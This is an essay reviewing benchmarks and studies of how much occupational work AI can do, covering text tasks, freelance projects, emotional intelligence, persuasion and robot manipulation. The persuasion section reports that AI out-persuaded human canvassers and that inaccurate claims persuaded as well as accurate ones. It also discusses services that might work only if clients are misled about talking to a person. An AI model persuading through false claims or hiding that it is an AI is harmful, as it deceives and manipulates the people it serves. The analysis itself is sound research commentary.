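A group at MIT took its tasks directly from O*NET. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had GPT-4 select the tasks on which a language model would save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. They tested 6,648 of these tasks through 12,078 specific examples, each with all the information needed to answer in writing. Five language models, out of a pool of 41, answered each example in no more than 700 words. Workers with relevant experience then gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the answer:

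| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | Useful after a person edits it | Not reported |
| 7 | Just good enough to use without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits | 27% |

A rating of 7 comes closest to completing a task end to end. However, the raters saw no human answers to the same examples and compared the AI's answer with their own idea of an average worker. The lack of human answers also makes the 60 percent hard to interpret, because managers don't accept every first draft from their staff either.

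That average includes many small and old models. For the best models of each period, the estimated success rate on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The longest tasks these models could complete with an 80 percent success rate never exceeded an estimated five minutes or so.

The newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025, so it doesn't measure what AI can do in late 2026. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce acceptable answers to between 88 and 97 percent of the examples, depending on task length. They call this a fast scenario because it assumes progress won't slow down. Even excellent human work might not reach 97 percent if raters disagree as often as the experts in GDPval did.

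### Do longer tasks fail more often?

METR's time horizons rest on the finding that AI fails more often at software tasks that take people longer. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across ordinary work and found a much weaker one. They fitted this curve to all their ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t))

Here p is the chance that a rater accepts the answer without edits, and t is the number of minutes a person needs for the task. The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 68 percent for a 10-minute task to 62 percent for a 100-minute task and 55 percent for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours).

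The figure 0.27 determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and the corresponding figure for METR's research and software tasks is 1.08. If an AI succeeds at tasks of a given length 60 percent of the time, making the tasks ten times as long would reduce its success rate to 53 percent on MIT's curve and 34 percent on METR's.

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways AI could spread through work, depending on the slope of the curve. If the curve is steep, a small improvement can take an AI from almost certain failure to almost certain success on tasks of a particular length, which they compare to a crashing wave. If it is flat, AI improves gradually on short and long tasks alike, which they compare to a rising tide. Their results fit the rising tide. With a flat curve, workers would have more warning, but fewer kinds of work safe from AI to move into.

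The slope also changes what a doubling time means. Suppose the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise by δ each month. If b is the slope, the length of task an AI can do at a fixed success rate doubles every

b × log₁₀ 2 / δ months.

A flatter curve therefore gives a shorter doubling time for the same improvement. MIT's estimated doubling time of 2.7 months is slightly shorter than METR's 89 days, but it reflects a much slower rate of improvement. With METR's slope, MIT's monthly improvement would double task length only about every 11 months.

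Estimates of the doubling time are unstable. In an earlier version of the MIT study, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated it at 3.8 months, using less than a third as many ratings. Their later estimate was almost a third shorter, although the estimated yearly gain in the success rate hardly changed, going from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which is the better choice when task length has so little effect.

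They considered several reasons why their curve might be misleadingly flat. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones barely changed METR's slope. Workers may misjudge how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the full gap with METR. The curves for individual models were also fairly flat. They find it most plausible that the gap arises because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while ordinary work is more varied and often has many acceptable answers.

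The 700-word limit is another possible cause. Mertens and colleagues think it had little effect, because 84 percent of the answers were shorter than 600 words. But the models were told to be brief, so short answers don't show that the limit didn't matter. A consultant's two-week report involves interviews, calculations and revisions. A test that supplies all the facts and accepts two pages of text may remove most of that work and still seem realistic to a rater.

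The Remote Labor Index has no such limit, and its results also cast doubt on using length as a general measure of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and perhaps rose slightly. The AI systems tested still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. METR's curve therefore seems to describe software work much better than remote work in general.

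### Why the scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers' completed projects | O*NET task statements |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours at the median | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| What the AI produces | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files | Anything from reports to 3D models and videos | Up to 700 words of text |
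| Human baseline | An expert's product | A freelancer's product | The rater's idea of an average worker |
| Standard | At least as good as the expert's | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Acceptable to a manager without edits |
| First result | 47.6% (best model) | 2.5% (best agent) | 60% (average of 41 models) |
| Latest result | Above 70 | 15.8% | Above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks, for models from 2025 |

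GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so differences between the AI systems can't explain the gap between the two tests' results when the Remote Labor Index launched. None of the three completed more than 2.1 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Project length doesn't explain much of the difference either. The average freelance project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task, but the AI systems did no better on the short projects than on the long ones.

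Both tests also give the AI most of the information it needs. GDPval puts the full context in the request, and for the other test, the freelancers supplied the briefs and input files they had worked from. In an office, an employee often has to find out what her manager wants and which colleague has the figures. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, so both tests probably overstate how well AI would handle a vague request.

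The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues say that earlier tests concentrate on software, research and writing, but freelancers also make animations, floor plans, product designs and music. Their clients notice inconsistencies, such as a house with three windows in one picture and four in the next. Many of the AI failures occurred because the systems could not see or hear what was wrong with their work and correct it. MIT's raters, by contrast, saw only text, which language models handle best.

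A complete project can also fail because of one bad part. Suppose a client orders a logo, a brochure, a website, a short film and a price list, and an AI has a 70 percent chance of doing each one acceptably. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. In practice the failures would not be independent, but the example shows how a system could do well on separate documents and still complete few whole projects.

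The tests also set different standards. GDPval graders choose between an AI's work and an expert's, so an AI can win with a flawed report if the expert's is worse, or lose with one that an employer would use. The Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept. MIT's basic standard is the easiest of the three because an answer only has to be good enough to use. When Mertens and colleagues required the quality of an average worker, the share of acceptable answers fell from 60 percent to 49.7 percent.

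*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to each team creating its own tasks. That is fair, but standard task lists don't solve the problem. The MIT group started from O*NET and still had to turn one-line task statements into specific requests, then decide how much information to provide and what sort of answer to accept.

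### Three narrower tests

JobBench consists of 130 tasks in 35 occupations, based on duties that workers were keen to delegate to AI. Li and colleagues identified them from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against documents. One JobBench task for reporters requires the AI to combine several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find which limits were exceeded and identify the communities most at risk. The corresponding GDPval task is to edit an article using sources that somebody has already assembled.

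The files in JobBench tasks are often cluttered and sometimes contradict one another. The AI gets credit for a conclusion only if every step in the reasoning behind it is right. On the harder half of the tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7, earned an average of 45.9 percent of the available credit, which is not the same as finishing 45.9 percent of the tasks.

For JobBench, Li and colleagues also had several AI agents attempt each proposed task, and kept it only if the attempts together met more than 90 percent of its requirements. This removes impossible or badly written tasks, but it would also remove a reasonable one that only a person can do. A language model also grades the answers. Its grades closely matched a stronger model's, but the bathroom picture shows that AI judges can miss the same errors.

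*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tests what AI knows about occupations, including manual ones. Its 480 questions cover 116 occupations and draw on regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies as sources. One question is how much of a certain kind of anaesthetic gas a vet may allow in the air while operating on a large animal. The answer is no more than 2 parts per million over a sampling period of up to an hour. The models had to choose from six answers without looking anything up.

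Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4 percent. The leading models scored about 78 to 80 percent on questions for doctors, nurses and similar occupations, but only 36 to 43 percent on those for office and administrative jobs. GPT-5.4 got every question wrong for actuaries, sheet metal workers and game wardens. Each occupation had only about four questions, so these zeros are weak evidence about any one job. The low scores for office work are more surprising, since MIT's raters accepted 64 percent of the AI answers for office tasks. A model may write a good letter but still incorrectly answer a question about a rule that clerks are expected to follow.

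Knowing a rule is also different from applying it. A model could know every safety regulation for sheet metal and still be unable to cut the metal. The test could also underrate the models, because a worker who forgets a number can look it up and the models could not. ORQA is most useful for finding gaps in knowledge that tests of digital work would miss.

In the first part of the Open Source Economic Index, Somerstep and colleagues matched public ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks. They found that people used ChatGPT for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations. An earlier index, based on conversations with Anthropic's models, put the figure at about 4 percent. These figures measure what people try to do with AI, not whether it succeeds.

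In the second part, the researchers generated nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and tested Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, on them. The model had to complete each job by giving commands to other software. It followed the overall plan well, averaging 4.08 out of 5, but got only about 60 percent of the individual commands right. A booking assistant with similar errors might take the right steps, finding a flight, reserving a seat and sending a confirmation, but book the wrong date.

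A simulated user improved the model's overall plan but made its commands less accurate. These results are preliminary because Kimi-K2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the software and the user. Real customers are likely to be less predictable than the simulated user.

### What the tests leave out

A good score on any of these tests would not show that AI can do 80 or 90 percent of human work, because each test measures performance only on selected tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can automate whole digital professions. They still expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. That seems right, since a system that can finish a brochure is useful to a marketing manager even if it can't persuade her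 colleagues to approve the brochure.

Tests of AI agents concentrate on computing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched 43 sets of such tests, with 72,342 tasks in total, to O*NET. Krishnan and colleagues report that efforts of this kind have found a strong bias toward computing and mathematical jobs, while large parts of the labour market are underrepresented. Averaging the scores from all these tests would therefore give programming far more weight than it has in the economy. Adding more programming tasks would make the average more precise but no more representative.

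The tests also leave out most work that involves dealing with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. MIT's examples have to fit into a single written request. An AI can therefore be tested on planning a difficult meeting but not on taking part in it. GDPval also omits work that relies heavily on unwritten know-how, private personal information or a company's own software, although a good deal of office work involves all three.

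GDPval removes physical work in two steps. First, an occupation qualifies only if at least 60 percent of its tasks are digital, according to GPT-4o's labels and O*NET's ratings of how relevant, important and frequent the tasks are. This rule would almost certainly exclude dishwashers and home health aides. Second, the test covers only the digital tasks within the occupations that qualify. If exactly 60 percent of an occupation's work is digital and an AI scores 80 percent on a fair sample of it, the AI has shown that it can do 48 percent of the occupation's work. The test provides no evidence about the 40 percent that is not digital.

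MIT's filter has its largest effect on manual occupations. The March version of the study reports the share of tasks that passed the filter in each group of occupations. Multiplying this by the share of AI answers that workers accepted gives a rough idea of how much of the whole task list the models covered:

| Group of occupations | Tasks that passed the filter | AI answers accepted | Rough share of all tasks |
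|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |
| Management | 91% | 56.0% | 51% |
| Healthcare support | 42% | 68.0% | 29% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |

The models covered only about a fifth of the tasks in repair work, which has the highest acceptance rate of the 22 groups in the study, and about half of the tasks in computing, which has one of the lower rates. These figures overstate what the models can do, because many of the tasks that passed are only partly written work. For example, a model gets full credit for a heating repair task if it writes good instructions for a repair that somebody else has to carry out. The figures also give every task equal weight and include weak older models, so they don't estimate what the best AI can do today.

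A similar correction is needed to estimate the share of all work in the economy that AI can complete. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimated that purely digital tasks within AI's cognitive abilities take up 44.7 percent of American working time. If an AI scored 80 percent on a representative sample of those tasks, that would correspond to about 36 percent of all working time. The true share could be higher if the AI could also do some of the physical or specialist work left out of the sample, but confirming this would require testing that work.

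## Can AI do work that depends on feeling and relationships?

Tests of computer-based work mostly leave out dealing with other people, so their scores are little evidence of how well AI can do affective work. Affective work also involves several different abilities. A nurse looking after a frightened patient has to notice that he is afraid, even if he says he is fine, and respond in a way that calms him. Over a week of shifts, she has to build enough of a relationship that he tells her when something is wrong. She also has to care what happens to him and answer for her mistakes. A machine could be good at noticing fear but still be unable to care about the patient or answer for its mistakes.

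### Emotional labour and social skill

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in her 1983 book *The Managed Heart*. She meant managing one's own feelings, for pay, to produce a particular state of mind in someone else. She studied flight attendants, who have to stay warm towards rude passengers, and bill collectors, who have to make debtors uneasy. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot that stays polite to an abusive customer has no anger to hold back. It may have the same effect on the customer without doing emotional labour, and a task measure would normally record only the effect.

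Economists usually measure social skill instead. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate O*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on five points: how often the worker interacts with others, how complicated the communication is, how much emotion she has to manage or understand, how much she collaborates, and how well she has to read social cues. A task's social intelligence score is the average of the five ratings. They cite a 2017 study by the economist David Deming showing that jobs requiring social skills had grown substantially.

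An average like this doesn't distinguish coordination from compassion. Suppose chairing a weekly project meeting gets ratings of 10, 7, 3, 10 and 6, while telling a family that a patient has died gets 5, 8, 10, 3 and 10. Both tasks average 7.2, but an AI that could run the meeting might do very badly with the family. Krathwohl's affective levels have the opposite limitation, since they measure only how deeply a person holds a value.

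### Recognising emotion

Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

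| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Matches situations with the emotions they cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for someone in distress | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Chooses constructive thoughts about a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Chooses how to respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

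In one question from the last test, a colleague bursts into tears because he is losing his job, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The five options range from listening until he calms down a little, at the risk of being late, to telling him the meeting is too important to miss.

The comparison with people makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The human scores come from the original validation studies of the tests, where most participants were university students, not counsellors or nurses. The questions for several of the tests are also available online, so they may have been in the models' training data.

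Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests to find out whether a model could do more than recognise familiar questions. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as hard as the originals on average, but some differed greatly. People scored 93 percent on the new version of STEM and 69 percent on the original, while the new version of GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the old one. ChatGPT-4 had received the correct answers to the original questions it got wrong. Even so, raters found that very few of the new situations closely resembled old ones, which suggests that the model had usable knowledge of emotions and not just memorised answers.

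Models have done less well on other tests. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts these scores with those from EmoBench, a 2024 test on which models fell well short of people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items written by experts in English and Chinese. The best English scores were 60 percent for recognising openly expressed emotion and 38 percent for hidden emotion.

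In one workplace scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature but doesn't explain how to improve it. The junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models thought the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The models tended to mistake quiet resistance for hurt. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a colleague in the room could also have used the speaker's face and tone of voice.

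### Responding in a way that helps

Lv and colleagues also compared how the models replied to people who were upset, and found that recognising an emotion and responding well to it are separate skills. They ranked the replies with Elo ratings, in which a model gains points by winning comparisons with other models. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5 came second of the nine models at recognising and reasoning about emotions but eighth at responding to them. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, came sixth at recognising and reasoning about emotions but first at responding.

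A Chinese-language example shows the difference. A woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, recognized that she was hurt because he could remember someone else's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed possible solutions.

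GPT-5 came second in English at helping people regulate their emotions but last at matching their emotions and sounding natural. A reply can therefore seem cold and still contain useful advice. Elo ratings only compare the models with one another, so even the top model may comfort people less well than an ordinary friend. A reply that wins a comparison also may not make anyone feel better the next day.

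Some evidence suggests that AI can write more sympathetic messages than professionals. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT 3.5's answers to patients' questions in an online forum received higher ratings than doctors' for both quality and empathy. Writing such replies is close to the real task in a clinic that answers patients by message, but it is much less like the work of a doctor on a ward, who may have to stop explaining when she sees that the patient has stopped listening.

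Written tests of empathy are still tests of language, because whoever wrote the question has already done much of the work of noticing how someone feels. The question about the weeping colleague tells the test-taker that he is sad and desperate, whereas a real colleague might only go quiet and start tidying his desk. The test-taker also gets a list of responses and doesn't have to carry any of them out. A person may know that she should listen patiently but fail to do it at the end of a long shift. A machine has the advantage of not getting tired, but it still has to find the right moment to speak.

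A randomised trial of a therapy chatbot would be better evidence than a written test, because it can measure whether people's symptoms improve. If the comparison group is on a waiting list, the trial can show that the chatbot is better than no treatment. To show that the chatbot can do a therapist's task, researchers would have to compare it with therapists treating similar patients, and check on both groups of patients again months later.

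They would also have to look for rare but serious failures. Lv and colleagues had models rate the severity of psychological crises on a five-level scale. In English, the best model was right 72 percent of the time and the worst 42 percent. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signs were mixed. For example, several gave high risk ratings to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating the danger is safer than missing a suicidal patient, but a therapist who treated every complaint about work as an emergency would soon lose her clients' trust.

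### Persuasion and fundraising

The strongest evidence that AI can change what people do through conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a series of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their views, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

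| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coached group had also practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

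The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked by text with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

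The AI's advantage probably came largely from information, though fundraisers may think of their work as a matter of rapport. In the donation experiment, its instructions were to explain what a donation achieves in practice. In the first two experiments, it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a similar speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and their ratings of feeling understood by about 7.

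The human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The AI may therefore have achieved the result of affective work without doing much of it, just as a polite chatbot can please an angry customer without having to control its temper.

These results have limits. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces. The participants were talking to strangers, and the most they could give was £1. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Across the first three experiments, the AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human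 persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Raising money is also different from helping the donor. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Judged by the money raised, a canvasser who misled donors into giving more would have succeeded at her task, while a counsellor who cheered up her clients with false claims would not have succeeded at hers.

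### Does it matter who is replying?

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They report that earlier research has not found messages to be less persuasive when labelled as AI-generated. An argument for a new railway, for example, may be equally good whether a person or an AI makes it.

Comfort could depend more on whether people think it comes from a human or an AI. "I know how you feel" is partly a claim about the speaker, and it may lose its effect if the listener thinks the speaker can't feel anything. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same reply and telling one that a nurse wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any difference in how comforted the groups felt would be due to their beliefs about who wrote it. If an AI service works only when clients think they are talking to a person, its provider has to deceive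 them to get the result, and a blinded test would overstate how well the service works when clients know the truth.

Philosophers and psychologists often distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing some of that feeling. Written tests measure cognitive empathy. There is no comparable test for whether a machine has affective empathy, so a client who wants it has no good reason to believe a chatbot can provide it.

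### Presence and shared history

A text conversation also leaves out physical presence. A nurse can lower her voice, sit down beside the bed or hold the patient's hand, and she can see whether he relaxes. How much this adds depends on the task. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Persuasion may therefore need less human presence than people expect. But these findings don't show that a frightened child can be comforted just as well without someone there to hold their hand.

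Relationships take longer to test. A home health aide may know that her client's wife died in March, that he hates talking about it before breakfast, and that he says he isn't hungry when he can't open a jar. An AI could keep notes on this, but it would have to recognise what was worth noting and use it tactfully weeks later. Long-term memory was a particular weakness of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored in 2025.

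None of these studies followed one person's relationship with one AI for months. The follow-ups in the persuasion experiments show only how long the effect of a short conversation lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already trusts, such as friends or a family doctor. A task measure that tests only first meetings could therefore overestimate how well an AI performs with regular clients.

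### Who answers for the work?

Holding values and bearing responsibility are even harder to test from an AI's replies. A care-home assistant who sees a colleague steal from a resident has to report it, even if that makes her unpopular. An examiner can check whether an AI would report the theft too. If it does so reliably, employers may not care whether it has values in any deeper sense.

Responsibility depends on what happens after a mistake. A nurse can apologise, lose her licence or go to court. If a hospital uses an AI, it can pay compensation and its managers can lose their jobs, so someone can still be held accountable for the machine's work. But that responsibility falls on the hospital or its managers, and a measure that credits the AI with the whole task would leave out their contribution. This contribution matters in persuasion, for example. Listeners in the persuasion experiments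 could hardly detect inaccurate claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI than on its audience.

### Is a human carer part of the service?

People disagree about whether an AI that gets the same results as a person has done the same task. Some think the task is complete if the client is helped. Others think care from a person is part of what the client needs, so a machine can at best provide a substitute.

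Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT provide a framework for the second view. They call it EPOCH, after five groups of human capabilities: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. On empathy, MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* summarises their view that AI may detect an emotion, but a person can form a meaningful connection and share the experience. Rigobon (2026), in *The EPOCH of AI*, also lists trust, genuineness, physical presence, nonverbal cues and accountability. He adds that these human capabilities are not always good, since a swindler, for example, also relies on trust.

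Loaiza and Rigobon sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 750 clusters and scored each cluster on its risk of automation, the potential for AI to help workers with it, and its reliance on EPOCH capabilities. They compared these scores with changes in American employment between 2016 and 2024. All five groups of capabilities were associated with job growth, and hope, which includes vision and leadership, had the strongest association. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that the tasks O*NET added in 2024 relied more on EPOCH capabilities than older tasks did, and that workers were doing such tasks more often.

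These data show that employers wanted more of this work, but not that AI was unable to do it. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the period came before chatbots were widely available. Loaiza and Rigobon call their regressions non-causal in *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). An ageing population, for example, would create more jobs for carers whatever AI could do. A high EPOCH score also reflects the researchers' judgement about what AI lacks, so it isn't evidence for that judgement.

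Their argument about trust is more useful. They write that banking depends on trust, which requires emotional safety as well as consistent service, and that asking a chatbot is not the same as asking a person. The persuasion experiments weaken the claim that machines can't win people over, since participants gave more money after talking to the AI. But those participants didn't know what they were talking to, and deciding what to do with a £1 bonus requires far less trust than handing over one's savings.

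People can prefer a human for a task even when a machine does it at least as well. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet fans still watch people play. A dying patient may want company from someone who will also die one day. A better chatbot would not satisfy that wish, because greater skill would not make it mortal.

Supporters of the first view can reply that people often confuse the purpose of a service with the way they are used to getting it. Shoppers once had to deal with a cashier to buy milk, and some enjoyed the chat, but many now use a self-checkout because they mainly wanted the milk. Preferences can also change as machines improve. Few patients would accept a much less accurate diagnosis to hear it from a kind doctor. And without a chatbot, many people would have no one to talk to at three in the morning, let alone a skilled counsellor.

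This reply is convincing when the client wants a result that can be described without mentioning who provides it, such as a settled complaint, better sleep or fewer panic attacks. That probably covers a good deal of paid affective work. The reply fails when the client wants another person's attention itself, as the dying patient does.

### What would count as success?

If helping the client is all that matters, a task measure should count the AI as successful when clients do at least as well as they would with a competent worker. Someone who doesn't know which clients had the AI should judge the results, late enough that a temporary benefit would have faded. The measure should use the client's goals, not only the employer's, and should not count results that depend on false claims. For a complaints handler, success might mean that the problem stays solved. For a therapist, it would mean that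 clients have fewer symptoms months later and that the AI misses no more emergencies than a human therapist would.

If the human relationship is part of the service, an AI would have to match a person's results, and clients who knew it was an AI would have to accept it even when a person was available at a similar price. The prices need to be similar because someone who can't afford a counsellor may settle for a chatbot without thinking it as good.

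The two standards can give very different shares of work that an AI can do. A hospice worker might spend 30 hours a week answering families' questions and helping them through difficult days, and 10 hours sitting with dying patients who want a person beside them. If an AI gets equally good results in the first 30 hours, but families who know it is an AI accept it for only 18 of them, it can do 75 percent of the work by the first standard and 45 percent by the second.

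If the task that fills the last 10 hours is defined as having a person there, no AI could ever complete it, and the AI's score could never rise above 75 percent. Removing those hours from the list would raise the two shares to 100 and 60 percent even though the AI had not improved. The clearest solution is to publish both shares for the 30 hours and state that the other 10 hours, a quarter of the job, require a human by definition.

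## Can AI do work that depends on the body?

Although a machine can't give a dying patient the company of another person, it could in principle draw the patient's blood. This is routine work that a nursing student can learn within weeks, but it includes most of what makes manual work hard for robots.

The nurse first finds a vein. Some veins show as a faint line, but others lie too deep to see, so she feels for them with a fingertip. Robots rely mostly on cameras. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated humanoid robots whose control programs received camera images and often joint positions, but no touch data.

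She then holds the needle at a shallow angle with one hand and stretches the skin with the other, so the vein doesn't roll away. A rigid needle is easy for a robot to hold, but skin, sleeves and plastic tubing are harder to handle because they change shape when touched.

The needle has to pierce the near wall of the vein but not the far wall. The nurse judges this partly by feeling the resistance drop. A robot without force sensors would have to work out from pictures what is happening under the skin.

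A nurse who misses a vein can change the needle's angle slightly or try the other arm. Recovering from errors like this can greatly raise the success rate. A robot that gets each step of a five-step job right 95 percent of the time will complete the whole job only 77 percent of the time. If it can notice a failed step and try once more, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to almost 99 percent. But developers train robots mainly on recordings of success, which contain few examples of what to do after a mistake. When Wang and colleagues generated extra training examples by computer, for instance, they kept the successful ones.

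The patient may also flinch or faint while the needle is in his arm. The robot has to detect this at once and withdraw the needle safely. A mistake here could damage a nerve, which is more serious than dropping a box in a warehouse.

An engineer could avoid several of these difficulties by building a machine only for drawing blood, with a cradle to keep the arm still and ultrasound to locate the vein. This would add just one task to the work AI can do, while a nurse uses the same eyes and hands to draw blood, change a dressing, open a stiff jar of ointment and turn a patient in bed.

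### How a robot learns a task

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Many developers now build policies as vision-language-action models (VLAs), which one program can use for many tasks. They usually work as follows:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from pictures and text to recognise objects and follow instructions.
2. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person driving the robot by remote control. NVIDIA added several thousand hours of such recordings, from several kinds of robot, to the training data for its GR00T N1.6 policy.
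3. They adapt the policy to a particular robot and job. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, used 449 recordings, about 13 hours in all, to teach four policies to move objects from one bin to another. None of them could do it without this step.
4. At work, the policy receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the towel in the other bin".
5. It produces an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements. A separate controller turns these into commands to the motors, and the policy then looks at new images and produces the next chunk.

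Some newer policies, called world-action models, also learn to predict how the scene will change as the robot moves.

Many policies act on the current camera images and retain little from earlier ones. In one simulated task in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an object passes out of sight on a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. A policy that keeps no record of earlier images has no way to tell which kind to pick. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that none of the five policies in its simulated tests succeeded when the task depended on knowing that a hidden object was still there.

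### How well do robots do in tests?

Arkhangelskiy ran PhAIL for Positronic Robotics, a company that tested other developers' policies on one robot arm. The arm had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries between bins, with 30 seconds allowed for each item. The operator didn't know which policy was running. The launch announcement for PhAIL gives these results:

| What did the work | Items per hour | Items moved in time |
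|---|---|---|
| A person's bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| A person driving the robot | 330 | 100% |
| π0.5, from Physical Intelligence | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA, from Hugging Face | 18 | 10.8% |

People moved about four times as many items by hand as they did through the robot, so the arm, the gripper and the remote controls explain part of the gap between people working by hand and the best policy. But people driving the robot still moved about five times as many items as the best policy, and the arm and gripper can't explain that difference. The best policy also ran for only about four minutes on average before it failed or needed help.

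Small changes to the setup made a large difference. When the camera stood on the opposite side from the bin the robot was emptying, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. Arkhangelskiy used each policy's standard training recipe, so a team that tuned its policy for this job could probably do better.

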